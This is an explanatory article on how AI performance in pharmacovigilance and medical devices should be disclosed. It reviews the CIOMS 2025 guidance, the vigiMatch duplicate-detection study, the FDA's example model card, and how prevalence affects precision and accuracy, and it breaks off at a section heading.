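# Disclosing AI performance evaluations to users and regulators in safety-critical domains

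## Who discloses an AI system's performance to whom, and why?

A performance disclosure is information about how well an AI system did in an evaluation and how the evaluation was done. Developers give it to the organisations that buy or commission their systems, and those organisations pass it on to their staff, to regulators and sometimes to the public. It matters most in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill someone and the person relying on the system usually cannot test it. Examples include medical devices, hospital software, automated vehicles and pharmacovigilance, which is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines and vaccines, mostly after they are on the market. In December 2025 an international expert group published a detailed list of what to disclose about AI systems used in pharmacovigilance.

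The group belongs to the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body that the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO founded in 1949. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025), took more than three years to write. The group first met in May 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and the group later rebuilt its draft around general principles because it expected a prescriptive document to go out of date quickly. Durand (2025), a group member who works at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), said in the talk *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* that 46 organisations replied when CIOMS opened the draft to public comment in May and June 2025. CIOMS (2025), in the minutes of the meeting that followed, counted 1,024 comments on specific passages. Many asked for more detail, and the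 group turned down several of these requests, including one for a checklist for developing a risk strategy.

The report offers legally non-binding principles and good practices, and it states that the views are its members' own and not necessarily those of their employers. Who those employers are still helps in judging how much weight the guidance carries. The published membership includes 25 people from pharmaceutical companies (a few of them former employees), 18 from regulators and three from universities. The companies that would have to make many of the disclosures therefore had the most members. Software vendors, who are first in the chain of disclosure, had none, though some sent comments. The member from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to leave before the group finished because of the agency's policy under the current administration. FDA staff did comment on the draft,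 but the final text can't be taken as a statement of what the FDA expects.

### From a case report to a safety signal

Suppose a 70-year-old man faints two days after starting a new blood pressure tablet, and his pharmacist reports it. The report becomes a case report, a record of one suspected adverse reaction in one patient. Staff at the manufacturer or the national drug agency check how urgent it is, enter it in a database, and translate the pharmacist's words into standard codes, so that "passed out" and "fainted" are filed under the same medical term. Then they look for duplicates, since the man's doctor may have reported the same episode.

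Analysts next search the whole database for safety signals, meaning information that suggests a new, or newly understood, causal link between a medicine and an adverse event. They often check whether a drug and an event appear together in the reports more often than expected from the rest of the database. If fainting stands out for this tablet, experts read the individual reports and consider the timing, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and other possible explanations. If the reports still support a possible link, the signal goes on to formal evaluation with independent data, such as clinical trials or patient records.

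Adverse event reports are poor data for statistical analysis. Ball, Talal and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Trust but Verify*, an account of the FDA's experience by agency staff and university researchers. People report only some of the adverse events that occur, nobody knows exactly how many patients took the drug, there is no control group, and the reports are often incomplete. The process therefore still relies heavily on expert judgement, and an error made early is hard to notice later.

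AI has been applied at nearly every step of handling adverse event reports. Software has helped to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s, and such systems now run on VigiBase, the WHO's global database of reports, and on the FDA's database. Other systems code the names of medicines, sort incoming reports for human review or search the scientific literature for adverse events. Statistical signal detection dates from the late 1990s. More recently, researchers have tried using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to summarise case narratives and draft follow-up letters to reporters. Much of this research has not reached routine use.

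Not everyone agrees that all of it counts as AI. CIOMS uses a broad definition that includes rules written by hand. One commenter, from Merck Animal Health, objected that a person with a calculator could do the statistics behind signal detection. The group kept its definition but acknowledged that organisations may use a narrower one internally. An organisation that does not class a tool as AI then has no reason to report the tool's performance under an AI policy.

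### The chain of disclosure

Drug companies seem to get much of their AI from software vendors, whose systems are mostly absent from the public literature. Outsiders therefore learn about these systems only if someone in the supply chain passes the information on. Broadly, the vendor or in-house developer informs the organisation that deploys the system, and that organisation informs its end users and the regulators. The deploying organisation needs the information to decide whether to use the system, safety reviewers need it to judge how far to trust a particular output, and regulators need it to check whether the company is meeting its obligations. Under EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI, as CIOMS summarises it, the company that holds the marketing authorisation for a medicine must itself validate, monitor and document the performance of the models it uses, including those it buys from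 others.

The direction of disclosure also changes over a system's life. At the outset the deploying organisation has to do the telling, because a developer cannot evaluate a system properly without knowing what it is for. CIOMS sets out the sequence in a governance grid, condensed here:

| Stage | Who informs whom | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting requirements | Deploying organisation informs developer | Intended use, role of human staff, expected outputs, how to evaluate performance |
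| Development | Developer informs deploying organisation | Type of model, acceptable inputs, training, known limitations |
| Sign-off before deployment | Developer informs deploying organisation | Results of the performance evaluation and how it was made |
| Close monitoring after deployment | Developer informs deploying organisation, which informs end users | Deviations in performance |
| Routine use | Deploying organisation informs end users and, in some cases, regulators | That AI is in use, with explanations to build trust |

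The grid is weakest in its last row, which omits performance results even though it covers the longest stage of a system's life and the people who act on its output. Elsewhere, the report says that everyone from end users to regulators should understand a system's strengths and limitations, and it calls for periodic monitoring during routine use. But a company that filled in the grid cell by cell could leave its evaluation results with the project team and never show them to the reviewers who act on the system's output.

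One exchange during the public consultation clarified which test results should be disclosed. Two commenters from Bayer argued that the draft would rule out large language models in drug safety, since a company using such a model could not describe the model's test data. The working group concluded that they were thinking of the tests a developer runs when building a model, such as OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT. The group meant tests of the specific application, such as using ChatGPT to extract the suspected drug from a case narrative. At its final meeting, in September 2025, it reworded the passage to ask for results on the specific task, according to the minutes (CIOMS, 2025). This reading is sensible, but it leaves more work to those who apply the model, because a drug company can no longer meet the demand by forwarding the model maker's benchmark scores, and somebody has to build a test set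 from real drug safety data.

Sometimes developers disclose an AI system's performance to users within the same institution. The FDA developed tools for its own safety reviewers, and Ball and colleagues report that the reviewers were slow to accept them although performance appeared adequate. The reviewers came to accept an algorithm that finds duplicate reports. Its developers had mapped its features onto the steps reviewers already followed by hand, and reviewers could verify a proposed duplicate fairly easily. They were much less receptive to an algorithm that estimated whether a drug had caused the reported event. The correct answers for that task were uncertain, since three experts who sorted reports by whether a causal link was at least possible all agreed on only 61% of them. This is the agency's account of its own tools, not a controlled comparison, so it cannot establish which factor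 mattered most. It does suggest that a good score persuades people less when they cannot check the output themselves and when experts disagree about the right answer.

### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" in this field covers four disclosures, and an organisation can make any one of them without the others.

The organisation can disclose its use of AI by noting on the record that software, not a colleague, proposed the match. CIOMS gives the example of a case narrative that software wrote from coded fields, which an assessor may reasonably weigh differently from the patient's or doctor's own words. If nobody marks the software's contributions, developers may later use them as the reference standard (the labels they treat as correct when scoring a system), and the next model will then learn the previous one's mistakes.

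The developer can describe the model, such as whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network, its training data, the inputs it accepts and its known limitations. Publishing the full code and parameters also lets other researchers replicate the system, but most safety reviewers would learn very little from the code of a complex model.

An explanation describes how the system arrives at its outputs. For one pair of reports, the explanation might be that the drug, the date and the patient's age all matched. A person can read this directly from a simple model. Complex models need a second method to estimate which factors counted, and these estimates can be incomplete or wrong. Large language models will also produce reasons for their answers on request, but CIOMS warns that these reasons are generated text and give no direct access to the computation that produced the answer.

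A performance report states how often the system is right, what test data was used, and who judged the outputs. None of the other three disclosures contains this information. Confidence scores are easily mistaken for it, because a system that labels an output "95% certain" appears to be reporting its own performance. The score means little until someone has checked how often outputs with that score are correct.

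### Explainable and still poor

Of these, explanation and performance are the easiest to confuse. For example, a rule might flag two reports as duplicates only if the drug, adverse event, patient's age and event date are all identical. This rule is easy to explain, because anyone can read it and see why it flagged a pair. But it misses the duplicate reports about the man who fainted, because his pharmacist gave his age and his doctor left it out. Knowing why the rule missed the duplicate doesn't correct the database.

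To measure how often this happens, an evaluator needs pairs of reports that human experts have already classified as duplicates or not. The invented figures below are for 1,000 such pairs, of which 100 are duplicates.

| | Really duplicates | Really different cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule flags the pair | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 50 |
| Rule does not flag it | 60 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 950 |
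| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The basic metrics all come from these four counts.

- Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of real duplicates that the rule finds: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives, or 40/100 = 40%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates: true positives divided by all flagged pairs, or 40/50 = 80%.
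- Specificity is the share of different cases that the rule correctly leaves alone: true negatives divided by true negatives plus false positives, or 890/900 = 98.9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the rule gets right: (40 + 890)/1,000 = 93%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this rule as 93% accurate. A reviewer who relied on it would leave 60 of the 100 duplicates in the database, where they make a drug appear to have harmed more people than it has. The example is exaggerated for clarity, but the direction is realistic. CIOMS notes that rule-based methods for finding duplicates are easier to implement and more widely used than statistical and machine-learning methods, but perform less well. Conversely, people use machine translation because it works better, even though nobody can usefully inspect the neural networks it depends on. CIOMS does not claim a general trade-off between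 readability and performance. A readable model can perform well, but testing is needed to find out whether it does.

The CIOMS report contains no such worked introduction to the metrics. The group had drafted one but removed it as off topic. When several organisations asked for it during the consultation, the group instead cited a paper from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish institution that runs VigiBase for the WHO. Readers of a disclosure are therefore expected to know already what the percentages mean and what they depend on. The 80% precision in the example comes from a test set in which one pair in ten is a duplicate. Duplicates are far rarer among all the possible pairs in a real database, so a much larger share of the pairs flagged by the same rule would be false alarms.

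## What should a performance disclosure contain?

A precision of 80% means little unless the reader knows what data the developer tested on and who decided which answers were correct. CIOMS lists eight things to disclose about an AI system's performance. Only one covers the scores, and four concern the test data and the people who labelled it. The other three are comparisons with alternatives, results for parts of the data, and examples of the system's output.

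### The eight items

Under *scope of evaluation*, developers describe the test data, where it came from, and how it differs from the deployment domain, meaning the data, population and setting in which people will use the system. Suppose a company has a tool that spots adverse events in free text and tests it only on English reports written by doctors. The tool may do much worse on patients' reports or on reports in Spanish, and a buyer who sees only the score can't anticipate this. Some mismatches are harder to notice. CIOMS advises testing signal detection methods on historical safety signals instead of side effects already on drug labels, because the reporting patterns differ. A high score on well-known side effects is therefore weak evidence that a method can find new ones. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed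 83 studies and found that many used narrow datasets and did little testing on data from elsewhere.

*Sampling* covers the mix of items in the test set. Positive controls are items known to belong to the category the system looks for, such as confirmed duplicates, and negative controls are items known not to belong. Prevalence is the share of items that truly belong to the category. Developers should report the prevalence in both the test set and real use, and explain how they adjusted for any difference. They should also disclose any data augmentation, which means adding altered or artificial items. Developers often add extra positive controls when the category is rare. This inflates precision, so readers need to know the mix to judge whether the figure would hold up in practice.

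The *reference standard* item covers the definition of each category and any written guidelines the labellers followed. Organisations differ in how sure they want to be before they call two reports duplicates. One organisation may even need a loose standard where a person reviews every suspected pair and a strict one where software deletes duplicates automatically before signal detection. Readers who don't know the definition can't tell whether the developer means the same thing by "correct" as they do.

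Under *human input*, developers state the labellers' qualifications, whether several people labelled the same items, and how well they agreed. If experts often disagree, as FDA experts did about whether a drug had caused an event, a system's score partly depends on which expert supplied the labels. Developers also state who worked alongside the system during the test, because results obtained with experienced assessors correcting its output may not carry over to a team of new staff.

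*Summary metrics* are the scores. CIOMS wants developers to use standard metrics or justify using others, and to report them at a decision threshold (the score above which the system flags an item) that suits the intended use. Developers who report a composite metric should also report its parts. The F1 score, for example, combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The simple duplicate rule from the previous section, with 80% precision and 40% recall, has an F1 of 0.53. A rule with 40% precision and 80% recall has the same F1, but most of its flags would be false alarms, while the original rule would miss most of the duplicates.

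The *benchmarks* item covers comparisons with other methods, including human performance, and results on public test sets where these exist. Without a comparison, the reader can't tell whether a recall of 70% is good or whether a much simpler tool would have done as well.

Under the item on *subsets and sensitivity analyses*, developers should report results for parts of the data, such as one country or age group, and results after changing something in the model or the test. A system can fail for one group even if its average result is good. Developers who have done no such analysis should say so, which is useful because readers easily overlook a missing one.

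Finally, *qualitative review* means giving representative examples of correct output, false positives and false negatives. These let a reader see whether a person would catch or forgive the errors.

The list has two surprising gaps. It doesn't cover whether the developer kept the test data separate from the data used to build the system, so a company could fill in all eight items for a test set on which it had trained the model. CIOMS discusses this separation at length elsewhere in its report, where it advises developers to fix their design decisions before they first open the test set. The list also omits any measure of statistical uncertainty, so a result from 50 test cases can look as reliable as one from 50,000.

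### How vigiMatch was tested

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses vigiMatch to find duplicate case reports in VigiBase. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new version, vigiMatch2025, against vigiMatch2017, which has been in use for over a decade. They work or worked at the centre, so this is a developer's test of its own system. One of them, Niklas Norén, was also a chapter lead for the CIOMS report. As expected, the paper meets the list better than most. It cites a review that found 25 papers on duplicate detection in drug safety, most of which gave no details of their methods or performance.

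vigiMatch compares two reports at a time and gives each pair a score. Matching details raise the score and conflicting details lower it. A match on a rarely reported drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated reports are unlikely to share a rare drug by chance. vigiMatch2017 judged rarity by worldwide figures. This caused trouble in countries where a drug that is rare globally is in everyday use, since unrelated reports there looked suspiciously alike. vigiMatch2025 uses each country's own figures. It also compares all the relevant dates in a report, including those in the free text, and has separate models for drugs and vaccines. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the pair as suspected duplicates.

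#### Scope

Barrett and colleagues used a copy of VigiBase from 2 January 2023, which held about 36 million reports. They excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines because these were so numerous and had unusual reporting patterns, which left about 27 million drug reports and 1.8 million vaccine reports. By subtraction, they removed roughly 7 million reports, or about four in five of the vaccine reports. The exclusion is reasonable and they disclose it clearly, but the vaccine results apply only to the remaining fifth. The copy was also nearly four years old when the paper came out, and VigiBase had grown to 44 million reports by January 2026.

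#### Reference sets and labellers

The evaluation drew on labelled pairs from six sources.

| Source | Duplicate pairs (drugs / vaccines) | Who labelled them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uppsala Monitoring Centre | 630 / 316 | At least one of the paper's authors |
| FDA "Gold" | 131 / 0 | At least two FDA safety reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements |
| FDA "Silver" | 555 / 0 | The FDA's own software found them and one reviewer confirmed them |
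| Lareb (Netherlands) | 1,121 / 104 | 118 pairs by hand, the rest from cross-references between reports |
| AEMPS (Spain) | 1,732 / 38 | 16 pairs by hand, the rest from cross-references |
| MHRA (United Kingdom) | 7,260 / 183 | All from cross-references |

The Uppsala set also contains 871 pairs that are not duplicates. Barrett and colleagues trained the model on 60% of the Uppsala set, checked it on 30% during development and kept 10% for the final test. They trained on none of the five outside sets, and used half of each for checks during development and half for the final test. They therefore report the information about independence that the CIOMS list omits.

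Most labels in the Dutch, Spanish and British sets come from a field in which the sender of a report can give the case's earlier identification number. vigiMatch2025 uses the same field as evidence that two reports are duplicates, so it can find many of the answers on these sets by using the field that produced the labels. Barrett and colleagues recognised the problem and measured recall again with this feature switched off. vigiMatch2025 still found a larger share of the drug duplicates than vigiMatch2017 in every set.

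*A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes their full guideline for labelling pairs of reports by hand. Labellers classify each pair as duplicates, "otherwise related" (such as reports about two members of one family) or unrelated, deciding "as if you had to place a bet". The guideline describes duplicates as pairs the labeller would want to show an assessor, report back to the country concerned, or have the option of excluding from statistical analysis. CIOMS treats showing pairs to an assessor and excluding them from analysis as reasons for different standards, so it is unclear which use the precision figures fit best.

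#### Precision and recall

Barrett and colleagues measured precision and recall on different data. The five outside sets contain only duplicates, so they can measure recall, the share of duplicates the system finds, but not precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates. To measure precision, the researchers fed random pairs from the database to each model until it had flagged 100. This took 20.5 billion pairs for the new drug model, which suggests how rare duplicates are. A medical doctor on the team then labelled each flagged pair.

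| | vigiMatch2017, drugs | vigiMatch2025, drugs | vigiMatch2025, vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs compared to reach 100 flagged | 22.2 billion | 20.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, lowest and highest across reference sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |
| Real duplicates found per report in the database | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The last row is a custom metric, and the paper explains why it is included. Nobody can count the duplicates a model misses among billions of random pairs, so the random sample can't measure recall directly. But both drug models saw the same stream of random pairs, so the one that found more real duplicates per pair probably has higher recall. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the reference sets.

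The 13-point gain in drug precision is less certain than it looks, because each headline figure comes from only 100 flagged pairs and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 27 points. The recall results for drugs are more certain because they come from thousands of pairs. The recall results for vaccines come from fewer than 200 test pairs across four sets, with only about 19 in the Spanish set.

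The threshold in vigiMatch2017 is the average score of known duplicates. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of known duplicates will fall below the threshold, so the model's low recall is partly a result of where its developers set it. vigiMatch2025 had better precision and recall, so the comparison still favours it. However, the paper gives results at only one threshold for each model. Barrett and colleagues mention that users can adjust the threshold to favour precision or recall, but readers can't see how much of each they would gain or lose.

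At 54% precision, nearly half of the flagged drug pairs are not duplicates. That may be fine if an assessor checks each pair, but software that deleted one report from every flagged pair would also delete many reports of separate cases.

#### Agreement between labellers

For the precision test, the doctor's labels were final. The paper's first author labelled the same pairs independently to measure agreement. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree perfectly, was 0.67. Barrett and colleagues consider this sufficient, though they would have liked more labellers. CIOMS prefers labellers who don't know which model they are helping to test, and both labellers here co-wrote the paper that introduced the new model.

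Labellers at the Uppsala centre also see less than national agencies do, because countries remove some details before they send reports to VigiBase. Even a careful human working only from the VigiBase versions would therefore miss some pairs that a national agency knows to be duplicates, so 100% recall on these sets can't be achieved. The paper discloses this limit but doesn't estimate the best recall a human could reach.

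### Where the vigiMatch paper is thin

Benchmarks are the weakest item. The only comparator is the centre's own earlier version, vigiMatch2017, and there is none for vaccines because the centre had stopped using vigiMatch2017 on vaccine reports after too many false alarms. Barrett and colleagues count the FDA's duplicate finder as state of the art alongside vigiMatch2017, but they don't test against it. They explain that it uses details missing from VigiBase, which would make a comparison hard to interpret. This is a fair reason, but readers still can't tell whether vigiMatch2025 is better than the alternatives or only better than its predecessor.

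Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on all the reports from three unnamed countries, and the doctor checked a small sample of 15 flagged pairs per version in each country. In one African country with 19,042 reports, vigiMatch2017 flagged 42,933 pairs. Keeping a single report from each group of suspected duplicates would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's total, yet none of the 15 pairs checked was a real duplicate. vigiMatch2025 flagged 409 pairs there, and 6 of the 15 checked were real duplicates. In a second African country, none of the 15 pairs checked for vigiMatch2017 were real duplicates, compared with 13 of 15 for vigiMatch2025.

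The overall precision of 41% did not reveal how badly the old system, vigiMatch2017, was failing in particular countries. The results don't show how common the problem was, because the researchers picked the two African countries partly for their known high rate of false alarms. In the European country, vigiMatch2017 did slightly better than the new version, with 8 correct pairs out of 15 against 6. Samples of 15 are too small to show which version is better there, but the result doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the new version is better "in every way that we measured". The published paper includes a warning, missing from its earlier version, that 15 pairs are too few for strong statistical support. It does not break down results by patient age, type of reporter or type of drug.

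The examples of correct and incorrect output are informative, although Barrett and colleagues put them in a supplement and don't explain how they chose them. One missed duplicate was a pair of detailed reports about the same man. Both narratives gave his age as 48, but it was coded as 42 or 43 in one record. The conflict triggered a safeguard that rejects pairs whose age, sex and dates don't match on balance, even though the overall score was high enough to flag the pair. One false positive was a pair of practically identical reports with no ages or dates. Under the guideline, the labeller couldn't call them duplicates without more evidence, but they may well have been, in which case the measured precision is slightly too low.

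Another example exposed a fault in vigiMatch. The software adds points for matching vaccines and adverse events, then deducts points for matches that tend to occur together. For one pair of childhood vaccine reports, the credits were 7.36 and 9.95 and the deduction was 22.19, so the matches lowered the pair's score. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a set of matching drugs and events should never do this. They trace the error to an approximation that fails when particular vaccines and events dominate a country's reports. A reader who saw only the recall figure would not know that some of the missed duplicates come from a calculation error that the developers could fix.

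### The FDA's example model card

A model card is a short standard document that states a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes an example card for medical devices. The FDA doesn't require a card and doesn't want manufacturers to treat the example as a template. The agency based the example's design on research with users and intended it for readers without technical training.

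The card covers much more than performance. It first lists the device's name, version, date and model architecture, and its regulatory status if the card appears outside the FDA's own summary. It then gives the intended users and patients, instructions, benefits, place in the clinical workflow, inputs and outputs, and degree of automation. Separate sections then cover performance and limitations; risks, updates and monitoring; and the data used to develop the device. The table compares these fields with the eight CIOMS items.

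| Information | CIOMS's eight items | FDA's example card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and date of the system | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | No | Yes |
| Reproducibility of output | No | Yes |
| Intended use, users and degree of automation | No | Yes |
| Data used to develop the system | No | Yes |
| Monitoring and updates after deployment | No | Yes |
| Prevalence in the test set and in real use | Yes | No |
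| Labelling guidelines, labellers' qualifications and agreement | Yes | Reference standard only |
| Results at a threshold suited to the use | Yes | No |
| Comparison with other methods | Yes | No |
| Results for subsets | Yes | Known biases and gaps in the data only |
| Examples of correct and incorrect output | Yes | Known failure modes only |

The table slightly understates what CIOMS covers because it omits a separate list for describing the model, which includes the intended use, the role of human staff and the training data. Even the two lists together would not require a developer to give confidence intervals, the version of the whole system or a plan for monitoring it. The word "precision" may also confuse anyone using the CIOMS and FDA documents together. CIOMS uses it for the share of flagged items that are correct, which is listed in the FDA's card as "positive predictive value".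 In the FDA's card, "precision" means reproducibility, or whether the device gives consistent results.

The two documents probably differ because they are meant for different readers. A doctor choosing a device needs to know which patients it is for and what to do with its output. The CIOMS list suits a specialist who wants to scrutinise the test. Neither document is enough for a company that has to inform both.

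The FDA also publishes a completed card as part of an example public summary for a fictional device that uses heart recordings to screen for "Disease X". Some of what the card omits, including results by race, age, hospital and recording machine, appears elsewhere in the summary. The summary also explains in plain language that if 200 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device will correctly flag 168 of them and wrongly flag 136 healthy people, or about 0.8 false alarms for each correct flag. A similar passage would improve most disclosures.

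But the same summary contains a mistake that a disclosure should help readers catch. A table compares the new device with an older one on the market and lists their sensitivities as 87% and 82%. The 87% comes from data set aside during the model's development. In the separate study of 25,000 patients at five health systems, the new device's sensitivity was 84%, so its lead is two percentage points instead of five. Readers can discover this only because the summary reports and labels the results from both datasets.

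Filling in the FDA's card for vigiMatch2025 would reveal gaps that the eight CIOMS items don't. Its developers would have to state in the field for degree of automation whether a person checks each flagged pair, which determines whether 54% precision is acceptable. The monitoring field would be partly blank, because Barrett and colleagues write that they have not yet determined how much drift in the model's behaviour is tolerable after deployment.

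## Which numbers show how a system performs on rare events?

The 54% precision of vigiMatch2025 is a much better result than the 93% accuracy of the invented duplicate rule, because nearly all pairs of reports describe different cases and accuracy counts every such pair a system leaves alone as correct. Many other tasks in drug safety also involve finding something rare. Most reports have nothing to do with pregnancy, most combinations of a drug and an event are not side effects, and very few words in a case narrative are people's names.

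### Why accuracy misleads

In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published three months of tornado forecasts, of which over 96% were correct. Critics soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) retells the episode and shows that Finley was still the better forecaster. Of the 100 tornadoes he forecast, 28 occurred, whereas chance alone would have given him about two and always forecasting "no tornado" would have given him none.

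A system for removing names from British adverse event reports shows the same effect. Patients and health professionals send these reports to the Yellow Card scheme, and the free text sometimes includes people's names, which makes it hard to share. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) adapted BERT, a language model that can label each word in a text, to find and mask the names. They tested it on 5,042 narratives drawn at random from nearly 50,000 kept out of training. Four annotators marked the names and found them in only 71 narratives. The test counts tokens, defined here as unbroken runs of letters or digits, so "Mr A Khan" is three tokens.

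| | Really a name | Really not a name | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System flags the token | 155 | 127 | 282 |
| System does not flag it | 24 | 263,145 | 263,169 |
| Total | 179 | 263,272 | 263,451 |

Recall is 155/179, or 87%. Precision is 155/282, or 55%. The false positive rate, the share of non-names that the system wrongly flags (1 minus specificity), is 127/263,272, or 0.05%. Accuracy is 99.94%. Software that never flagged anything would make 179 errors instead of 151 and score 99.93%, so the system improves accuracy by only one hundredth of a percentage point, even though it finds 87% of the names.

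Accuracy can rank a useful system below a useless one. Meldau and colleagues also tried adding hand-written rules, such as flagging the words after "Dr". This version found two or three more name tokens, but its false positive rate rose to 0.17%, or about 450 tokens wrongly flagged. Its accuracy is therefore about 99.82%, lower than that of software that flags nothing.

The paper gives the same number of non-name tokens, 263,272, for these narratives and for a separate test set of hospital records, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Precision and recall don't use this number, so an error wouldn't affect them. The paper also counts 156 narratives with at least one wrong flag, but only 127 wrongly flagged tokens. This may be because the scoring rule doesn't count an ordinary word masked along with a name as an error, provided that the system masks the whole name. If so, the 55%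 is slightly too high.

The average also doesn't show how much detection varied with token length. The system found 102 of the 108 longer tokens (94%) but only 53 of the 71 tokens with three characters or fewer (75%), many of them initials. Three-quarters of the tokens it missed were short. This breakdown helps readers judge what leaked, because initials usually reveal less than a surname.

### How precision depends on prevalence

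Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. In the Yellow Card test, names made up 0.068% of tokens, and the system flagged 86.6% of them. Correctly flagged names were therefore 0.866 × 0.068% = 0.059% of all tokens, and wrongly flagged words were 0.048%. Because these rates are nearly equal, precision is only a little over half.

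If recall and specificity stay fixed and only the mix of the test set changes, the same software gets very different scores.

| Test set | Share of tokens that are names | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half names, half other words | 50% | 99.9% |
| Narratives chosen because they probably contain names | 1.35% | 96% |
| Random Yellow Card narratives (the real test) | 0.068% | 55% |
| Text in which names are ten times rarer | 0.0068% | 11% |

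A vendor who tested on the balanced set in the first row could truthfully advertise 99.9% precision, but a buyer whose texts contain few names would find that nearly half of the masked words were not names. Accuracy moves the other way, from only 93% on the balanced set to a higher figure where names are rare. The table's figures are calculated by varying only the share of names, and real texts differ in other ways too. When Meldau and colleagues trained BERT only on hospital records, it found 66% of the names in the Yellow Card test instead of 87%, so recall on one kind of text may not hold on another.

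Results from one public challenge closely match the formula. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes how 11 teams built software to spot early cancerous changes in camera images from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers measured each system's precision at the threshold where it found 90% of the abnormal images. The best system's precision was 32% on the full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal. The organisers expect about one abnormal image per 100 normal ones in practice, so they also drew 1,000 samples with that mix. The same system's median precision on these samples was 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that the formula predicts. A doctor would see about two false alarms for each correct alarm with the full test set's mix,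 and nearly 28 with the mix expected in practice.

The 3.5% figure is the relevant one for clinical use, but a reader could easily take the wrong figure from this paper because it describes the full test set as reflecting real-world prevalence.

The same system had a high AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.920. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Because it doesn't depend on prevalence, it is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* (Kostić, Krpan and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of models for antibiotic safety often report AUROC alone.

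Duplicate detection is the extreme case. CIOMS gives the example of a database of one million reports in which 10% have a single duplicate. There are about 500 billion possible pairs of reports, of which 50,000, or one in 10 million, are duplicates. A false positive rate of 0.05%, as in the name-removal test, would produce about 250 million false alarms. Even if the system found 80% of the duplicates, there would be more than 6,000 false alarms for each duplicate it found.

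Turning the formula round gives the false positive rate that a target precision requires:

false positive rate = recall × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision

To reach 80% recall and 50% precision, the system can wrongly flag at most one in 12.5 million non-duplicate pairs. For 90% precision, the limit is about one in 110 million. This is hard but possible, since vigiMatch2025 wrongly flagged 46 of 20.5 billion random pairs, or about one in 450 million. A specificity of "99.9%" or even "99.999%" is therefore not useful for judging a duplicate finder. Developers need to report specificity to enough decimal places, or give the number of false alarms per million items.

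### Test sets enriched with positives

Developers add positives to a test set because a random sample may contain few or none. Meldau and colleagues found only 71 narratives with names in a random sample of 5,042, and a random sample of 5,042 pairs from the database in the CIOMS example would almost certainly contain no duplicates. But how developers find the extra positives can distort recall as well as precision.

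Meldau and colleagues enriched their training data but not their test data. They used software that started from lists of common names and looked for similar words, then learned from the annotators' corrections. This worked less well for initials, so they wrote text patterns to find more of those. Of the 467 narratives they collected, 299 (64%) contained a name, compared with 1.4% in the random sample. The 1.35% in the table above comes from their training data.

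If they had used the same search to build the test set, precision would have risen to about 96% just because names would have been more common in it. Recall would probably have risen too, since a search that starts from common names tends to find names that are easy to recognise. If the search had missed all short tokens, the system's recall would have been 94% instead of 87%. CIOMS warns more generally that the positives a heuristic (a rule of thumb for finding likely cases) overlooks tend to be the ones the AI system also overlooks. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025), to which CIOMS refers readers for more detail, also lists unrealistic class balance and a lack of difficult positives among the main pitfalls.

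If the developer has published recall, specificity and an estimate of the real prevalence, a reader can correct inflated precision by recalculating it with that prevalence. Inflated recall can't be corrected this way, because the difficult positives were never in the test set. A disclosure should therefore describe how the developer found the positives, not just call the test set "enriched".

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre measured vigiMatch's precision without enrichment by labelling only the pairs flagged in a random sample. This method takes less labelling, but a new version of the model will flag some items that nobody has labelled, and the developer has to label those before reporting the new version's precision.

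The name-removal study avoided this limitation because the annotators marked the names in every sampled narrative, so Meldau and colleagues could score BERT, the rules and the combination on the same data. That was practical for short texts, but no one could label 20 billion pairs of reports. When a developer used the method that needs less labelling, a reader should check that the precision figure comes from the version on sale.

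### Thresholds and the cost of errors

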